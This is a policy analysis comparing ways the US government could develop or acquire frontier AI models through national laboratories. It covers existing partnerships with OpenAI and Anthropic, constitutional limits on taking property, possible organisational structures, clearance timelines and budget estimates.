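| Shared machine under the Genesis Mission | Usually the site; the agreement decides the rest | Sole use of the machine | Partnerships at Argonne and Oak Ridge |

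A cleared AI laboratory could sensibly combine two of these. A private company would finance the power plant, the cooling and the outer building on federal land, and the government would own the inner hall, the chips and every drive that held weights. Congress would pay less at the start but would have to keep paying. If the chips for 100 megawatts cost $3 billion and lasted five years, replacing them would cost $600 million a year, which is the price of El Capitan.

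## Bringing an existing AI developer into the arrangement

To train a frontier model, the government would need skilled people as well as chips, and most people with that skill work for AI companies. Some of these companies already have partnerships with the weapons laboratories, but the partnerships are all much smaller than a GOCO laboratory.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers at Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

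That May, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By August, Venado was running o3 on the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other things.

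Researchers at the three laboratories query the model from their desktop computers, much as anyone uses ChatGPT, but the system is not connected to the internet. A few OpenAI employees are also involved. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances.

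Los Alamos is using o3, a finished model that OpenAI trained with its own staff before delivering it to the laboratory. To develop a successor, Los Alamos would need the training code, hundreds of experienced researchers and far more computing. The 100-megawatt data center proposed for the hypothetical developer would draw about 59 times as much power as Venado, the laboratory's supercomputer.

A finished model also goes out of date as newer ones appear, such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI announced in June 2026. A computer without an internet connection gets a newer model only when someone delivers it, and that model may need new chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, reports that intelligence agencies lacked enough of NVIDIA's latest chips to run current models on classified networks. The White House approved $9 billion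 for more chips, but Congress still had to agree.

### Anthropic's work with NNSA

In April 2024 NNSA began testing whether people could get help with nuclear weapons from Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs it could share, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial questions, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

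Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying questions and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the test questions must therefore have been worrying, whereas in real use almost none are. If the test had 300 questions, only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1 or 2 percent. With real users, the classifier raised false alarms over conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly classified them as harmless.

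These are Anthropic's own results, but the method is a good one for any government that wants to test private models. Neither side had to reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not have to relocate staff to New Mexico.

### When the government and a supplier fall out

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass domestic surveillance. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

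Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore (Axios, *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, 2026). NNSA told reporters that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*). The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

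The government did not break with Anthropic completely. According to The Decoder's summary, the White House chief of staff personally approved a contract for the company to keep supplying the National Security Agency. The draft contract barred the use of the model to process Americans' data and left out the demand for "any lawful use" that had ended the earlier talks. The government could evidently accept limits on use when it needed the model badly enough.

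If a supplier refuses a use or the government drops a supplier, a laboratory may lose a tool its staff rely on. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on" OpenAI's o3. When OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their partnership, they did not explain whether the laboratory could keep the model if the partnership ended. Any such contract should give the laboratory the right to keep running the installed version.

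### What partnerships expose

Jacob Wentz, in an analysis for CSIS, warned that each new partner gives hackers another way in. He also explained why there would be more to steal. AI developers are running short of good training data. The weapons laboratories have decades of archived experiments, and their supercomputers can simulate events that nobody has measured. A model trained on those results could help design the next simulation, which would produce more data. Unreleased weights and rare data would then be in the same place.

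The planned American Science Cloud would share laboratory data among government, companies and universities. Wentz wants strict identity checks for its members and would keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. He would also designate frontier AI developers as critical infrastructure so that they receive more government warnings about attacks. He bases his argument on known attacks on other targets rather than tests of the laboratories' networks, and the cloud's design was unfinished when he wrote. His advice on data is still sound, because a laboratory cannot take back data that has leaked from a partner.

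### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means its market value. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule. Weights and unpublished training methods would probably qualify.

Monsanto had given the government data about its pesticides. The Court held that the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to disclose them. A developer that knowingly delivers a model on similar terms would be in a similar position. The cheapest way for the government to get a model's weights is therefore a contract that the developer signs willingly.

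The President cannot seize a company on his own either. In 1952 Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

Patents are a smaller obstacle than trade secrets. Under a federal statute, the government and its contractors can use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation. No similar law covers trade secrets, and an AI developer's most valuable methods are usually secrets.

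If investors valued the hypothetical developer at $100 billion, a forced purchase would cost nearly five times NNSA's yearly budget for weapons work. The researchers could still resign afterward. Taking only a copy of the weights might cost much less, because the developer could still sell access to the original. The government would have to pay more if it used its copy to avoid paying for the service, or let a rival see it.

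### The developer as operator

Suppose the government makes the hypothetical developer the operator of a new laboratory. To comply with conflict-of-interest rules, the company splits in two, and the half that runs the laboratory gets separate owners. About 1,000 US citizens move to that half, assuming all are willing.

The commercial company keeps the weights it has already trained and sells or licenses a copy to the government. The contract gives the government title to everything the laboratory trains afterward, including new versions of the licensed model. The company can continue improving its own copy, so the two models gradually diverge. It also keeps its existing patents, and the operator can often own new ones.

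The Constitution requires no compensation if the company agrees to all this, but its board would still have to convince the shareholders. The company would lose a quarter of its staff, including 200 of its 300 best-paid people. The operator's fee would be small by comparison and would go to the new owners. The government would therefore have to pay a lot for the license and the split, and much of that money would be for researchers who are free to leave.

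The commercial company would have 3,000 people left, including the 500 noncitizens.

### A cleared division on a government site

The developer could instead remain one company and move its most sensitive work to a government site. The government would provide guards and secure networks there, while the company's researchers would do the work, remaining its employees and keeping their shares.

The company would own the weights, and the government would buy the right to use them. The government should also hold a sealed copy that it could open if the company withdrew or went bankrupt. After the dispute with Anthropic, both sides would negotiate hardest over permitted uses, and they should agree on these before the laboratories depend on the model. As at the weapons laboratories, the company could usually own the patents on new inventions.

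Shareholders would lose nothing at first. If the company later trained a model with its own money and the government forbade its sale, they could argue that the ban was severe enough to be a taking. Such claims seldom succeed. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, and anyone who invests in a frontier developer after the events of 2026 would struggle to argue that a restriction was unexpected.

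The 500 noncitizens would keep their jobs but lose access to the newest research. This arrangement would suit a government that cares mostly about preventing theft, but not one that wants to decide what the models are for, because the company would still set most of the research agenda.

### A weapons laboratory's own model

Los Alamos National Laboratory would like to build such models itself. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, its one-page statement from August 2026, proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including data from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". The plan depends on a national framework and sustained investment. The statement's listed contact is the laboratory's government affairs adviser in Washington, so it is best read as a request for money.

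Over about a year, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore trained a prototype language model together without pooling their secret data, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data and sent the updated weights to the others. Software averaged the three sets of weights into one model, which went back to each laboratory for another round of training. The researchers used free software from NVIDIA and Meta. Unlike the work with o3, this was model development, but the prototype is far from the frontier.

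The government would own the weights from the beginning and would have no shareholders to compensate. Many of the staff already have clearances. However, a model trained on nuclear test data might reveal some of it, so officials would probably have to treat the weights as Restricted Data. Even a very good model would then be of little use to an agency whose staff lacked the right clearance.

Skill and money are the main obstacles. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the government as a whole "can no longer set the pace" and could not keep up if purchases took five to seven years. NNSA had just authorized its first cloud system for secret and restricted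 data, in collaboration with Amazon's cloud business.

In 2025 Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science, according to CSIS. That would pay for less than 3 percent of the hypothetical developer's data center. A weapons laboratory could use that much money to build good specialized models, perhaps by adapting a published one, which would be a more realistic goal than matching OpenAI.

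### A new FFRDC that hires from several companies

A government could also leave every company intact and recruit from all of them. A university or nonprofit institute would run the new center and hire only people who could get clearances. Noncitizens at AI companies would keep their jobs and their access to their work.

The center would begin without model weights, so it would have to train a model from scratch, adapt a published one or license one from a developer. The contract could give the government title to everything the center trained. Companies would have no right to compensation when employees resigned to join the center, because employees are not their property. California, where many of the researchers work, generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

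Trade secrets would cause more trouble. A researcher can take her general skill to a new job but not her former employer's confidential methods, and a group from four companies would know four sets of secrets. If the group combined those secrets, all four companies could sue the operator. The center could reduce this risk by buying licenses from the companies first, and the companies might agree if each got access to some of the results.

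New recruits would also need time to learn to work together. A company's existing team already knows whose judgment to trust when a training run fails, but the center's staff would have to learn this during their first expensive run. The center also might not persuade many recruits to join for $695,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Who owns new weights | Effect on shareholders | People without a clearance |
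|---|---|---|---|
| Developer becomes operator | Government, if the contract gives it title | They sell part of the company and lose many of its best people | Stay with the commercial company |
| Cleared division on a government site | Company, with a license for the government | They keep the company but may face limits on sales | Keep their jobs but lose the newest research |
| Weapons laboratory builds its own model | Government | None | Limited to unclassified projects |
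| New FFRDC hires from several companies | Government, if the contract gives it title | They lose some staff, without compensation | Stay with their present employers |

Only the cleared division could keep selling its models freely. An FFRDC could not sell a competing product at all, whether a developer, a university or a weapons laboratory's operator ran it. Even the cleared division's freedom to sell is uncertain. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order barred foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad, from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

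### A timeline for the invented developer

The table compares the two arrangements that use the existing company month by month, starting when Congress approves the money. It assumes that setting up the operator's laboratory takes 17 months, as it did for Commerce's cybersecurity center, and that an ordinary contract with the developer takes six. It also assumes that all 1,000 citizens apply for clearances when the contract is signed, and that officials decide their cases in the published average times.

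The building dates are guesses based on the schedules for the Mission supercomputer and the Paducah campus. The table allows two years for a leased hall and four for a government data center.

| Step | Developer as operator | Cleared division |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed, clearance applications submitted | Month 17 | Month 6 |
| About 500 people cleared | Month 23 | Month 12 |
| Leased hall ready | Month 24 | Month 24 |
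| About 900 people cleared | Month 29 | Month 18 |
| Government data center ready | Month 48 | Month 48, if the government wants one |

The cleared division could start secret training in month 24 with about 900 cleared people. The operator's laboratory would have a similar number in month 29. Waiting for a government data center would delay either one by another two years, so a sponsor in a hurry would save more time by renting a suitable hall than by choosing the faster form of contract.

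### A budget for the invented developer

The government data center would cost about $5.6 billion at the Paducah rate, including its first set of chips. The yearly costs in the table below cover 1,000 citizens, with the noncitizens' 500 posts left empty. They include $2 million for each of the 200 best-paid people and an assumed $390,000 for each of the other 800, which is the Federation of American Scientists' rough figure for a new PhD at an AI company.

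| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Developer as operator | Cleared division |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the 200 best-paid people | 139 | 400 |
| Pay of the other 800 | 312 | 312 |
| Replacing chips every five years | 600 | 600 |
| Guards and other site security | 40 | 40 |
| Twelve federal examiners | 5 | 5 |
| Operator's fee or company's profit | 54 | 131 |
| **Total for the government** | **1,150** | **1,488** |
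| Pay that the government does not cover | 261 | 0 |

The security figure is the budget for the Kansas City plant, and the fee is the most Triad can earn in a year. The division's profit is assumed to be 10 percent of its spending on pay and chips. Electricity at $70 a megawatt-hour would add about $60 million to either total. Neither total includes a license for the starting model, which could cost more than anything in the table.

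Using the operator saves $77 million a year, the difference between the fee and the profit. The operator appears $338 million cheaper because that comparison leaves out $261 million in pay above the federal ceiling, which somebody has to cover or many of the 200 researchers will leave. Filling the 500 empty posts with citizens at the same pay would cost the government another $226 million at the operator's laboratory and raise the pay above the ceiling to $391.5 million.

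The division's figures depend on a price set by competition. If officials instead negotiated a price based on the company's costs, they would have to exclude the same $261 million. The company could absorb this amount more easily than an operator could, because it already pays these people from its commercial business and mostly in shares.

### Who could remove each obstacle

| Obstacle | Who could remove it | How |
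|---|---|---|
| Slow clearances | Agency | Assign more officials to decide cases and require fewer cleared posts |
| Doubt about who owns new weights | Agency | Settle it in the contract before training starts |
| Long wait for a government data center | Agency, for the first few years | Lease a hall |
| Pay above the ceiling | Agency for perhaps a dozen people, Congress for more | Use the existing exception, then pass a law |
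| Money for the site and chips | Congress | Appropriate it, probably every year |
| No clearance for noncitizens | Congress or the President | Create a new clearance or change the executive order |
| No general power to approve model releases | Congress | Pass a law |
| Duty to pay for property it takes | Neither | The Constitution requires it |
| Free-speech limits on classifying private research | Neither | Courts decide how far the limits reach |
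| Researchers who refuse to join | Neither | Better terms can only persuade them |

An agency acting alone could probably set up a cleared division on rented premises if it had money for the contract, but it could not create a laboratory that paid hundreds of researchers at market rates. These are judgments about current law, and a determined President might test some of them in court.

The power to approve releases matters because a laboratory would control only its own models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that courts would expect Congress to explicitly authorize a rule requiring this approval. In its view, the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Courts could therefore let the government stop a company from publishing weights but protect a paper explaining how to train them.

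Classifying research that a company has paid for would be harder. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The government would then have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In the 1990s, a federal district court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license to publish his encryption software, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Mark and Scher favor classifying dangerous AI research, which makes their warning about the courts more credible.

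This limit matters most for people who never join the laboratory. The government can require secrecy from the 1,000 citizens as a condition of their clearances. The 500 noncitizens would have signed only their employer's confidentiality agreement, and they would already know how the company trained its last model. To protect those methods, a sponsor would have to offer them enough to stay, and it should budget for that before it announces the laboratory.
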